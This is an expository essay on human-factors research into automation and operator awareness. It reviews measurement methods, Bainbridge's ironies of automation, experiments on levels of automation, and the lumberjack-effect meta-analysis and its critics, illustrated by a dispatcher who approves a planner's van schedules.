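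Self-ratings are much easier to collect. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), operators rate their own awareness after the work ends. But most studies have found no significant correlation between SART ratings and answers to probes. Moens and colleagues report Endsley's explanation that self-ratings reflect confidence and workload, and note that people who have just done well tend to rate their awareness higher. Ruth would probably rate herself highly. This is a serious defect when measuring an approver's awareness, because the dangerous case is when she is confident and wrong.

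Other researchers use observers' ratings or physiological measures. Eye tracking shows mainly what a person attends to, so it is limited to level 1 situation awareness. Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, tested two kinds of brain recording as alternatives, because freezing a simulation is impossible in most real workplaces.

### How well the scores predict performance

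Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, pooled 243 studies and compared how often each measure detected a difference that theory predicted, such as one between a good display and a bad one. SAGAT detected the difference in 94 percent of cases when researchers used it as intended, other real-time probes in 73 percent and SPAM in 64 percent. The average correlation between awareness and performance was 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM.

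Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, showed that Endsley's average correlation was too high because she had included only correlations that were statistically significant or nearly so. The median study had 24 participants, and at that size a correlation must reach about 0.27 even to come near significance on her test. Her average could therefore hardly have been small, even if the true correlations were. When Bakdash and colleagues included all 241 correlations reported in 38 of the papers, the mean fell from 0.46 to 0.29.

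She had also given a paper a full score for predicting performance if it contained at least one significant correlation. If the true correlation is 0.29, a single test on 24 people has a 41 percent chance of detecting it. The median paper ran three tests, so the chance that at least one would detect it is 1 − (1 − 0.41)³, or about 79 percent. This scoring method would therefore make a moderate relationship look nearly dependable. The critics made the same objection to the 94 percent figure but did not recalculate it.

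Endsley justified the filter by noting, correctly, that not all awareness is relevant to all performance. Knowing which van will be back first, for example, doesn't help a dispatcher judge van 7's battery. But a researcher has to decide which knowledge is relevant before seeing the results. In the dispatcher's case, the researcher could predict that people who know the reading is old will reject the trip more often, and then test only that prediction.

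Bakdash and five co-authors (2021) then ran a full meta-analysis of 678 correlations between situation awareness and performance, taken from 77 papers. The mean correlation was 0.26, so awareness scores accounted for about 7 percent of the variation in performance. Individual correlations could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60, and none of the ten awareness measures had an average correlation above roughly medium. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, also found a moderate positive association with performance.

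These results leave the ranking of the measures unsettled. Endsley's abstract rates SAGAT and SPAM as equally good predictors, but Moens and colleagues, relying on her review, call SAGAT the better one. They also acknowledge that the evidence for SAGAT's validity comes from reviews by Endsley, who invented it, though those reviews draw on over 200 studies by many different researchers. *Measuring situation awareness in health care providers* (2023) could not pool the five SAGAT studies it found because each had asked different questions.

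### A folk concept?

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, objected to the concept itself. They argued that terms such as "complacency" and "loss of situation awareness" are folk models, everyday labels that sound like explanations. A folk model replaces one broad term with another instead of breaking it down into measurable parts. It is also hard to disprove, and people easily stretch it to cover new cases.

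The charge of circularity is strongest where an investigator works backwards from an accident. The investigator says a dispatcher approved a trip because she had lost situation awareness, but the only evidence that she had lost it is that she approved the trip. In 1995, Billings warned against explaining errors this way. Dekker later added a moral objection, that investigators and courts now accuse people of "losing situation awareness" as if it were a kind of negligence.

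Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008, in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation*. They cited a large body of experiments on all three concepts and argued that researchers can measure each one separately from performance. For situation awareness, researchers can check a person's beliefs against the true state of the world. This answers the charge of circularity, at least for SAGAT. Ruth's wrong answer about old readings is recorded at 12:42, before she has approved anything, and she might still reject the plan for some other reason. Her answer and her decision are recorded separately, so a researcher can test whether one predicts the other.

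The reply is a weaker defense of the claim that awareness is critical to performance. Researchers have now tested that claim and found a mean correlation of 0.26 between the two, which is weak support. This result weakens the theory, but it also helps answer Dekker and Hollnagel's complaint about falsifiability, because it shows that evidence can count against the theory.

A different reply, *Broken components versus broken systems* (2015), responds to Dekker by arguing that systems, not people, lose situation awareness. The case of van 7 partly supports this. The driver knew about the hills, the planner's database held the time of the reading, and nobody had put the two together. But only the dispatcher can refuse the schedule, so what she knows still matters.

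### What the scores can settle about an approver

Freeze probes are well suited to testing the second premise. A researcher can have one group of dispatchers build schedules and another approve the planner's, freeze both at comparable moments, and ask the same questions. If the approvers do worse, they know less about the vans, and their scores at each level of situation awareness show whether they missed the readings or didn't understand them. Experiments have compared manual and automated work in this way.

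Situation awareness scores cannot show whether approvers will catch a bad plan or take over well, so both need to be tested separately. Ruth might reject the trip on a hunch, and Owen might foresee the breakdown and click "accept" anyway because he is in a hurry.

The questions also cover only what the person who wrote them thought to ask. If nobody in the dispatch office had realised that battery readings can go stale, nobody would have written the question about old readings, and Ruth would have scored four out of five.

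## Why operators lose track when a machine does the work

Freeze probes can show that one group of dispatchers knows less than another, but not why. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why automation might leave people knowing less. She wrote mainly about the process industries, with some examples from aircraft cockpits, and asked what work remains for a person after engineers have automated everything they can.

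### Bainbridge's ironies

In her account, designers may regard the operator as unreliable and inefficient and try to remove the operator from the system. But their own errors can be a major source of trouble in a running plant. Designers also leave operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate, often with little support. Operators then have to check that the automatic system is working and, when it isn't, take over or call someone more experienced.

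Experienced operators can move a process from one setting to another with very few adjustments, and the output settles quickly. Beginners overshoot, and the output swings back and forth around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so experts who have only watched for a long time may perform like beginners when they have to take over. They can't easily tell whether a swing comes from a fault in the process or from their own correction. Because takeovers happen when something has gone wrong, the operator needs to be more skilled and less busy than usual.

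Bainbridge comes closest to premise 2, that not choosing lowers understanding. People who run a process by hand remember the results of their predictions and decisions, including what they mean to do next, rather than raw readings. This picture takes time to build, and manual operators may come to the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly has no such picture and must act on very little information.

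The hypothetical dispatcher would build the same kind of picture if she wrote the schedules. She would have worked out at eleven o'clock that van 7 could make only one more long trip, and she would still know this at 12:40 without looking anything up. If she only approves schedules, she has no reason to work this out.

Bainbridge also makes an argument that applies directly to approving plans. A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, then asks a person to check them. The computer may weigh more factors, more quickly, than the person can follow, so the person can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable overall. But if human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear what the person should judge them by. Bainbridge calls this an impossible task. If a person must check the details, she says, the computer has to use methods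 the person can follow, at a speed the person can keep up with, even when these are not the most efficient.

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, so this argument is too strong. The dispatcher could not compute the best routes for ten vans in ten minutes, but she can see that a battery reading is three hours old. The argument does hold for faults that she could find only by redoing the planner's work.

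In her short paper, Bainbridge argues mostly from scattered studies and knowledge of how plants run. She mentions one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. She takes this as a sign of how much skill matters to people. Operators who keep their skill know they can take over, and without that skill the job is boring but carries heavy responsibility. The operators may also have distrusted the automation, or just wanted something to do at night.

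### Four explanations

Endsley and Kiris (1995), who tested these ideas in an experiment, attributed the out-of-the-loop problem to a loss of skill and a loss of situation awareness. They gave three possible reasons for the lost awareness: poor monitoring, a change from active to passive processing, and a change in the feedback that reaches the operator.

Poor monitoring has two causes. One is that people are bad at watching for rare events. Bainbridge cites Mackworth's vigilance experiments as showing that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the source instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve the problem either, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The other cause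 is complacency, which is checking a machine too little because it has been reliable. A complacent operator may be awake and busy with something else.

An operator who processes information passively may look at everything and still understand little. Someone choosing a route must relate the distance and the hills to the battery charge, while someone given a finished route can read the same figures without relating them. Bainbridge drew on memory research suggesting that people remember information better the more they have thought about its meaning. She wondered whether a display could be so clear that operators would take it in without thinking, and so learn little about the process. She also expected people who follow a computer's advice to react more slowly, and in a less integrated way, than people who work out the sequence of actions themselves.

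Automation can also change the feedback operators get. A pilot who flies by hand feels the aircraft respond through the controls. An autopilot removes that feedback and can even hide a fault by correcting for it. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 over the Pacific whose engine gradually failed while the autopilot compensated with the rudder, so the pilot did not know. When the autopilot could no longer compensate, the aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it close to the water. Bainbridge had warned that automation could camouflage faults in this way and wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Software without physical controls can hide information too. The planner's one-line summary, "all trips within range", leaves out the age of van 7's reading.

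Operators can lose mental skills as well as manual ones. People retrieve knowledge more easily if they use it often. Bainbridge thought that operators develop a working knowledge of a process only by using that knowledge and seeing the results, and that classroom lessons cannot replace this practice. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later operators would not have.

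In 2023, after about thirty more years of research, Endsley gave nearly the same reasons for lost awareness: poor information displays, vigilance and complacency problems, and loss of cognitive engagement. All of these explanations predict that people who watch a machine do a task will perform worse than people who do the task themselves. To tell the explanations apart, an experiment has to examine what the watchers don't know and what restores their awareness.

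| Explanation | What the operator should get wrong | What should remove the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Poor monitoring | Level 1 of situation awareness: they have not seen the readings | Fewer competing tasks, or a reason to keep checking |
| Passive processing | Level 2: they have seen the readings but not worked out what they mean | Doing some of the deciding |
| Changed feedback | Whatever the missing cue told them, however hard they look | Restoring the cue |
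| Skill loss | Possibly nothing about the current state; they are slow or clumsy when they act | Practice |

Skill loss also takes time, so it can't explain poor results from people who learned the task that morning. The other explanations are harder to separate than they appear in the table. A person who isn't thinking about the readings will probably look at them less, and when a cue is missing, even attentive people have less to think about.

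### Controlling and watching

Around 1980, the engineering psychologists Kessel and Wickens ran an early study comparing people who control a system with people who monitor one. In a tracking task, some participants used a control stick to keep a moving symbol on target, while others watched an autopilot do it. From time to time the system began to respond differently to the controls, and participants had to report the change. Those controlling the symbol detected the changes better than those watching.

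Changed feedback could explain this result, because the controllers could feel through the stick that the system had changed. Active processing could also explain it, because they constantly had to predict the system's response. Kessel and Wickens published another experiment in 1982 that helps to separate the two explanations. They trained people in one role and then moved them to the other. People who had learned by controlling were better at detecting changes when they later only watched, but people who had learned by watching gained nothing when they began to control.

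The trained controllers weren't holding the stick when they monitored, so its feel can't explain their advantage. Controlling had apparently taught them how the system behaves. For plan approval, this suggests that a dispatcher who has written schedules for years might review the planner's schedules better than one who has only ever approved them. It also supports the worry about the next generation of operators. But the experiment used a simple task with a moving symbol, and dispatchers can learn about vans in ways other than scheduling them.

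Kaber and Endsley cite this line of research as part of "much evidence" that how quickly and reliably people detect changes depends on whether they are in control. The evidence was always mixed, though. Ephrath and Young (1981) compared how well people detected aircraft control failures when monitoring and when controlling manually. According to Bainbridge, they found that overall control performance was better under manual control when people had a single loop to manage, but better with the autopilot in a cockpit simulator, where there was much more to do. Bainbridge concluded that computer help is best used when workload is high.

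Bainbridge also reports two results showing that the effect of automation depends partly on what people do with the time they gain. Johannsen and Rouse (1981) asked pilots how deeply they had planned ahead. In abnormal weather or other environmental conditions, pilots reported less planning with the autopilot on, presumably because it was dealing with the conditions for them. In aircraft emergencies, they reported more planning with it on, and the researchers suggested that the autopilot had freed them to think. These were self-reports, so they may not match how well the pilots actually planned.

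Ephrath (1980) described a study in which people did worse with a computer's help, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. A careful approver could be in the same position. If the dispatcher works out her own schedule to judge the planner's, she may understand the vans as well as before, but the planner only adds to her work.

### Complacency

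Studies that compare controlling a system with watching it usually give the watcher only one thing to watch. Real operators have other duties, and Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that these make a large difference. Their participants did tasks modelled on cockpit work, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored gauges and corrected faults. Participants were supposed to notice and correct any fault the automation missed.

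The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low rate, and alternated between the two rates for others. Participants with constant reliability caught about 33 percent of the faults that the automation missed, while those with alternating reliability caught about 82 percent. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. When participants had only the gauges to monitor, they detected failures very efficiently, whatever the automation's reliability.

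This last finding counts against the simplest boredom explanation, because participants who only had to watch the automation monitored it well. Those who missed faults had other work to do, and they apparently turned their attention to it once the automation seemed predictable. The experiment therefore supports the poor-monitoring explanation, particularly the version in which people shift their attention away from a machine that seems steady.

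Even the more reliable automation missed roughly one fault in eight, which no company would accept in a planner. Real automation can run for months without a failure, so we can't infer from this experiment how people would monitor it.

Calling the participants complacent is also debatable, because the word implies that they checked less than they should have. If a planner has been right two hundred times in a row, a dispatcher who is busy answering phones may be sensible to check its output only occasionally. Even a monitor who divides attention perfectly will miss some faults, so Moray and Inagaki (2000) argued that missed failures don't demonstrate complacency. To demonstrate it, a researcher has to work out how often an ideal monitor would have checked, and then show that people checked less often. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the later evidence and also treated complacency as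 a matter of where people direct their attention. They concluded that it arises mainly when several tasks compete, that experts show it as well as beginners, and that simple practice doesn't cure it.

Complacency is a real risk for an approver, but it offers limited support to premise 2, because a dispatcher who writes every schedule herself can also stop checking the age of the battery readings if they have always been fresh. Bainbridge made a similar point about manual operators, who notice odd behaviour in the variables they use for control but may be just as poor at noticing changes in other variables. To support premise 2, an experiment has to keep the task the same and vary only who chooses.

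### Five ways to choose a route

Endsley and Kiris did this in their 1995 experiment. The task was to choose routes in a car-navigation problem, with help from an expert system, a program that applies stored knowledge to reach a recommendation. There were five conditions:

1. **Manual:** the person chose without help.
2. **Decision support:** the system recommended a route and the person chose.
3. **Consent:** the system chose, but acted only if the person agreed.
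4. **Veto:** the system chose and acted unless the person objected.
5. **Full automation:** the system chose and acted, and the person had no part in the choice.

The consent condition is a small-scale version of plan approval. The researchers measured situation awareness with probes and asked participants to rate their workload. The expert system then failed, so all participants had to choose routes unaided, and the researchers measured how long the decisions took.

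Level 1 awareness did not differ reliably between conditions, and people who had left the choice to the system still knew the basic facts of the situation. Level 2 awareness, understanding what those facts meant for the task, was highest in people who chose for themselves and lowest in people under full automation. Decision time after the failure showed the same pattern, with the longest delays after full automation. Workload ratings did not differ reliably.

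People in the consent condition understood less than those who chose routes by hand, but more than those who had no part in the choice. When the system failed, they lost some time compared with the manual group, but less than the full-automation group did. Their results did not differ reliably from those of the group that received a recommendation or the group that could veto.

Endsley and Kiris concluded that the change from active to passive processing was the most likely cause. Their evidence fits this explanation better than the others. People still knew the basic facts, which they would have missed if they had stopped monitoring. They had no time to lose a skill. Choosing a route involves no steering forces, so there was little physical feedback to lose.

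This is the best direct support for premise 2 as it applies to approvers, but it is modest. Requiring consent preserved some of the understanding that people lost under full automation. It seems to have helped no more than the chance to veto did, although the lack of a reliable difference in a small experiment proves little. If there really is no difference, having to click "accept" doesn't by itself make people work out what the facts mean.

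The experiment also tested takeover only after an obvious failure, when the system stopped and people had to decide alone. Nobody had to notice that a working system had recommended a bad route, as the dispatcher must with van 7. The results therefore bear on premise 2 and on premise 4, about takeover, but don't show whether lower understanding leads operators to accept bad plans.

Many researchers concluded that a moderate amount of automation keeps people sufficiently involved. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012) points out that this was still largely an assumption, because few studies had systematically compared different amounts of automation, and those studies had mixed results.

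### The box game again

The evidence is mixed partly because of Endsley and Kaber's box game experiment. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reported in 1999 that students who let the computer do the selecting had higher awareness and less workload.

According to Kaber and Endsley's 1997 article, each student played four ten-minute trials. In two, the computer handed the student full manual control three times, at random intervals, for one minute each time. In the other two, the researchers froze the game three times to ask questions.

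As in the navigation study, only level 2 answers, about which boxes mattered most and how far work on each had progressed, differed reliably. But here the students understood most when the person did not do the selecting alone. They did better in blended decision making, automated decision making, supervisory control and full automation than in manual control. Plan approval could fit under either blended decision making or supervisory control in this scheme, so the result suggests that an approver would understand more than someone who chooses by hand.

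Recovery followed a different pattern. Students took back control faster and got through more boxes afterwards if they had been carrying out the actions themselves, one box at a time. They did worst after the two arrangements that let them line up boxes in advance for the computer to process. Kaber and Endsley thought these students had been concentrating on future boxes and lost track of the current one.

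Automated decision making appears in both lists, because students who worked at that level understood the state of the game relatively well but recovered relatively badly. This fits poorly with premise 4, which attributes poor takeover to poor understanding. People can apparently know what is going on and still be slow to act, because they haven't been carrying out the actions themselves. A dispatcher who approves schedules never sends an instruction to a van herself, so on this evidence she could follow the vans closely and still take over badly.

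### Why the two experiments disagree

Both experiments used freeze-probe questions and found a difference only in level 2 awareness, or understanding. Letting the computer choose lowered understanding in the navigation study but raised it in the box game. Chance may account for some of this discrepancy, since the box game compared ten conditions with only thirty students. Another plausible explanation draws on the researchers' own measurements.

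Choosing makes a person think about what the facts mean, but it also takes time and attention. Handing the choice to a machine improves understanding only if the time and attention it frees matter more than the lost thinking. In the box game, there were always more boxes than anyone could eliminate. Students playing by hand let the most boxes reach the centre, and Kaber and Endsley suggested that people who had to both form a strategy and select boxes had too little time to look at them all. When the computer took over selecting, workload fell and understanding rose. In the navigation study, workload ratings hardly changed, so giving up the choice probably freed little attention to make up for the lost thinking.

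Ephrath and Young found that manual control was better with one loop and the autopilot was better in a busy cockpit, which fits this account. The emergency in which pilots used the autopilot's help to plan further ahead also fits it.

The complacency experiment suggests that people may not spend the freed attention on the process. Parasuraman and colleagues gave people competing tasks, and many neglected the gauges. In the box game there was nothing else to look at, and each trial lasted only ten minutes, well short of the half-hour after which Bainbridge expected a watcher's attention to fail. Outside the laboratory, a dispatcher with a spare minute may answer her email instead of watching the process.

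This explanation is an attempt to fit existing results. To test it, researchers would have to give people the same problem under light and heavy workload, with and without other tasks, and compare those who choose with those who approve. None of these experiments did that. The doubts about student experiments apply here too, and Jamieson and Skraaning extend their criticism of levels of automation to human-factors models in general.

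Endsley's "automation conundrum", from her later summary of the field, holds that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely the people overseeing it are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. This may well be right as a general tendency, but the box game shows that it doesn't always hold, at least for awareness.

Premise 2 is therefore too broad. It is most plausible on a quiet shift, when writing the schedule would have been the dispatcher's main reason to think about the vans. If she has only ten minutes to route ten vans by hand, she may not have time to notice that van 7 last reported at 9:40. She would have time if she only had to approve the machine's schedule and used the ten minutes to look.

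## Routine gains and failure costs as automation increases

On a busy shift, then, approving schedules could leave the dispatcher better informed than writing them would. But human-factors researchers have mostly predicted that as a machine takes over more of a job, routine performance improves and failure performance gets worse. Person and machine do well together while the automation works, but the person copes badly when it stops or errs. Wickens called this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

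The lumberjack effect is the hypothesis that more automation improves routine performance but makes failures more damaging. For example, in one dispatch office, a program calculates how far each van can still go and the dispatcher writes the schedules. In another, planning software writes the schedules and the dispatcher approves them. If the hypothesis holds, the second office delivers more parcels on most days but has more trouble when its software fails.

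### Eighteen experiments in ranks

Individual experiments had given conflicting results, and most were too small to settle the question. In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues, including Wickens, pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation, a ranking that combines level and stage. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the team could not average them, as a meta-analysis normally does, and analyzed ranks instead.

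For each experiment, they ranked the conditions from least to most automated, then ranked them again by result. In the second ranking, two conditions shared a rank unless their results differed by a statistically significant amount. Kendall's tau, a correlation for ranked data, measures how well the two rankings agree. It runs from −1, where more automation always goes with a worse result, to +1, where it always goes with a better one.

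Suppose an experiment has three degrees of automation, and people recover well after the lowest but equally badly after the other two. The best result gets the highest rank, so the lowest degree gets 3, and the other two share ranks 1 and 2 and get 1.5 each. Tau compares the conditions in pairs:

- Low and medium: performance falls from 3 to 1.5, so the rankings disagree.
- Low and high: performance falls from 3 to 1.5, so they disagree again.
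- Medium and high: performance is tied, so the pair counts for neither side.

Tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by √(pairs that differ in automation × pairs that differ in performance). All three pairs differ in automation and two differ in performance, so tau is (0 − 2)/√(3 × 2), or about −0.82.

The team averaged the taus for each kind of result and tested whether each average differed from zero in the predicted direction.

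| Result | Experiments | Average tau | One-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | below 0.001 |
| Performance after a return to manual work | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |
| Self-rated workload | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |

The gain in routine performance is the best supported of these effects, with 12 of the 16 experiments showing it, three showing no trend and one showing a loss. The costs are less certain. Five of the nine experiments on returning to manual work found that people did worse after more automation. Awareness fell in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. The p-values for manual work and awareness come from one-tailed tests, which look for an effect in one direction only. Such tests are legitimate when a theory predicts the direction, but they make significance easier to reach. Two-tailed tests would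 double the p-values to about 0.06 for manual work and 0.10 for awareness, both above the usual 0.05 threshold.

Tau also ignores the size of an effect. An experiment in which the automated group recovered two seconds late counts the same as one in which it recovered an hour late, as long as both differences are significant. Subtracting 0.34 from 0.51 therefore doesn't show that automation is worth having on balance.

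The return-to-manual figure covers only total breakdowns, in which the automation stopped and people had to resume the task. The team counted following wrong advice as a sign of poor situation awareness and combined it with results from freeze probes such as SAGAT. The −0.29 for situation awareness therefore mixes what people knew with what they did, so using it to support premise 3, that people let bad plans through because they understand less, is partly circular.

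In the analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, the trade-off did not seem to depend on the number of competing tasks, the quality of the displays, or whether the participants were students, although 18 experiments are too few to rule such effects out. They also gave up the older advice that a medium amount of automation is best, because each step up seemed to add some risk when people returned to manual work.

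### The boundary between analysis and choice

The researchers found that one step up in automation seemed much worse than the others, the step from helping people gather or analyse information to also helping them choose what to do. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds of system, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for returning to manual work. The researchers concluded that people become far more vulnerable once a machine takes over some or all of the choosing. They explained this by the generation effect, the finding that people remember material better if they produced it themselves.

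This is the strongest form of premise 2 that anyone has drawn from pooled data, and it bears directly on plan approval, which lies beyond the boundary. But the −0.90 rests on very little. Only two of the six experiments measured how people returned to manual work. Manzey and colleagues' had a tau of −0.816 and Reichenbach and colleagues' had a tau of −1, which average −0.91, or the reported figure apart from rounding. The same three researchers ran both experiments, and two of them also worked on the meta-analysis. (The published routine values for the six average about 0.74 and not 0.68, a discrepancy that makes no difference to the argument.)

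The two experiments also strongly affect the overall result. The average tau for the other seven experiments on returning to manual work is about −0.17, half the published −0.34 for all nine.

Tau also can't show where in the ranking performance dropped. In the worked example, performance fell between the lowest and middle degrees. If people had done equally well after the low and medium degrees and badly only after the highest, their ranks would have been 2.5, 2.5 and 1. Tau would still be −0.82, because there would again be two disagreeing pairs and one tie. Manzey's −0.816 could therefore reflect a fall at the boundary or beyond it, and only the experiment itself can show which.

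### A life-support system with four kinds of help

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* describes that experiment. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch had 56 engineering students look after a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. The system normally kept oxygen, pressure and temperature within limits by itself. When something broke, an alarm lit up, and the student had to find the cause, order the right repair, and keep the system steady by hand for the minute the repair took. The students also had two small side tasks.

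Fourteen students worked without an aid, and three other groups of 14 each had a different one. The first aid diagnosed the fault. The second also listed the actions to take, which the student then carried out. The third and most automated aid diagnosed the fault, proposed the actions and carried them all out once the student confirmed, which is plan approval. The researchers told every student with an aid that it could be wrong and to check its diagnoses.

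The students worked through five 40-minute blocks. Everyone worked by hand in the first and last blocks. The aids assisted in the middle three and gave their first wrong diagnosis near the end of the fourth block.

| What the aid did | Average time to order the right repair | Time oxygen was out of range | Students who followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed the fault | 28.3 seconds | 143 seconds | 6 of 14 |
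| Diagnosed it and listed actions | 28.5 seconds | 138 seconds | 7 of 14 |
| Diagnosed it and acted on approval | 20.9 seconds | 103 seconds | 5 of 14 |

The routine gains match the lumberjack prediction. Students with any aid ordered the right repair almost every time, compared with about 91 percent for those without one, and the approvers were fastest. All three aids gave the same diagnosis, so the approvers must have saved seven seconds by accepting it sooner. They spent less time checking than the students who received only a diagnosis, and they skipped more checks on the hardest faults, where checking meant trying something on the system and watching the response.

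In the last block, which had no aids, nobody had become worse at diagnosing faults. The approvers declined only at keeping the oxygen steady by hand, which they did slightly worse than in the first block. Students with the other two aids had done this by hand throughout, and they improved. The researchers called the evidence for the approvers' decline weak.

Performance fell when the machine took over carrying out the actions. Students whose aid recommended actions did as well as those who only got a diagnosis, so both groups rank 2.5 and the group whose machine carried out the actions ranks 1. This experiment supplied one of the two values used to place the boundary between analysis and choice, but its own drop came later, between choosing actions and carrying them out. The result fits better with Kaber and Endsley's box game, in which students recovered well if they had been carrying out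 the actions themselves. It also suggests that students lost practice rather than understanding, since those who approved the machine's actions could still work out what was wrong.

The aid's wrong diagnosis tests a different ability, catching an error. In each group of 14 students with an aid, five to seven followed the wrong diagnosis. Without an aid, 13 of 14 students identified the same fault correctly. The amount of automation made no detectable difference, though groups this small could not reveal a small effect.

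All three aids did the analysis for the student, and the error was in that analysis, so students who chose the repair themselves based their choice on a false diagnosis. The same would happen to a dispatcher who writes her own schedules from a screen that shows van 7's charge as 60 percent but not when it was measured. She would make every choice herself and still send the van across town on an outdated reading. According to Premise 2, the danger is in giving up the choice, but a person who keeps the choice can still be misled by an error at an earlier stage.

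Complacency explains only some of the errors. Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened all the readings needed to recognize that it was wrong. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading as soon as the readings stopped fitting the diagnosis, while those who missed it did not slow down.

Manzey and colleagues examined this in a second experiment, in which 88 students used only the approval aid. They stopped the simulation as soon as a student had approved or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the student had seen. Eleven students approved it. Six of them had not made all the necessary checks, and four had made them but could not correctly report the readings. Only one knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis and approved it anyway. The researchers compared the four who had made the checks but misreported the readings to people who look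 straight at something without seeing it. So when the dispatcher approves a plan, a log showing that she opened van 7's battery page is not proof that she took it in.

Half of the 88 students saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Two of these 44 approved the later wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen the aid fail. Among the students who had seen the early failure, trust ratings recovered over about 20 correct diagnoses, but these students kept checking nearly everything.

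The participants were engineering students who had used the aid for a few hours, so the researchers thought the study might understate the loss of manual skill that would occur after months or years at work.

Some other studies also support the boundary between analysis and choice, though they were left out of the −0.90 figure because they did not measure a return to manual work. According to Manzey and colleagues, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) gave pilots aids for dealing with ice on the aircraft. An aid that identified the icing left pilots worse off when it was wrong, and one that also recommended a response did more harm. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found something similar in a command-and-control task, where wrong advice did the most harm when the aid recommended a single best decision. Lorenz and colleagues (2002), however, found that users recovered better with an aid that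 acted unless they objected than with one that only recommended actions, apparently because they spent more time checking. Those users had a fixed period in which to object, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared pilots who controlled the release of a weapon, after a computer had found and identified the target, with pilots under full automation. Those who controlled the release responded faster on a monitoring task. This suggests that keeping control of the final action helps people stay attentive, though faster monitoring doesn't necessarily mean better recovery from a failure.

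### How rare a failure has to be

Even if failures cost more under heavier automation, it can still be the better choice when they are rare enough. Let *B* be the benefit that the more automated system brings in each cycle in which it works, and *L* the extra loss in each cycle in which it fails, both in the same unit and both measured against the less automated system. If failures happen with probability *p* per cycle, the average result per cycle is (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*. The two systems come out equal when this is zero, at

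*p* = *B*/(*B* + *L*).

Suppose the planner's schedules save the two-office company 2 minutes of driving in each replanning cycle, compared with schedules that a dispatcher writes using the range program. When the planner fails, as with van 7, the company loses 298 minutes more than it would have in the other office. The break-even failure rate is 2/(2 + 298), or 0.67 percent, which is one failure in 150 cycles, or about one every three shifts at six cycles an hour. If the planner fails less often, the company saves time overall by letting it choose.

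The company can't judge the planner by its error rate alone, because *L* also depends on the dispatcher. If she catches half the bad plans before they do any harm, the average loss is 149 minutes and the company can tolerate a failure rate of 1.3 percent. If months of good schedules have taught her to accept every plan, and faults continue until two vans have stopped, the loss might double to 596 minutes, and the tolerable rate falls to 0.33 percent. Making the planner more reliable lowers *p* but may raise *L* because she checks less, so a company can't measure *L* in a trial with many failures and then apply it to a system that almost never fails.

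Average outcomes are also a better guide to automating delivery vans than nuclear reactors. A delivery company can spread the cost of a stranded van over a year of normal operation, but a nuclear plant operator may reject a system with a good average outcome if its worst outcome is bad enough.

The pooled experiments do not give values for *B* or *L*, because their results are ranks, which have no units. At best, they show that both tend to be greater than zero, and nearly all of that evidence comes from students.

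### Eight crews in a nuclear simulator

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect on licensed nuclear plant crews. Eight crews of three worked in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the whole plant, and ran test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system. They were assisted by a computerized procedure system, which had a manual version and three versions with increasing degrees of automation. Each crew worked through four scenarios, and in every scenario a valve failed to close and the crew had to deal with it.

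Awareness rose with the degree of automation, contrary to the prediction. The researchers found no reliable change in workload or in how well crews handled the valve failure. They concluded that predictions from simple laboratory tasks may not carry over to complex work, and advised practitioners to use them cautiously.

Four researchers, three of whom had worked on the 2014 meta-analysis, answered in the same journal. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation), made five objections:

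1. The automation never failed. A valve in the plant did, while the procedure system went on working. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the support disappears or gives wrong advice, and support that keeps working might be expected to help a crew deal with a stuck valve.
2. The awareness questionnaire asked operators how important various readings were, and not what the readings showed. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
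3. The operators themselves reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings too little weight.
4. Eight crews may be too few to reveal differences in how well they handled the failure.
5. The study had no measure of routine performance, so it could not test a trade-off between routine and failure performance.

The objection to the questionnaire seems the most damaging. It is like asking Ruth in the dispatch office whether battery charge matters when planning a long trip. She would say yes and score well while knowing nothing about van 7. The operators also filled in the questionnaire after each scenario, when they may already have worked out what had happened. The study therefore shows that automation did not stop crews from knowing what to care about, which has some value, but it provides little evidence about whether they knew the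 state of the plant when the valve stuck.

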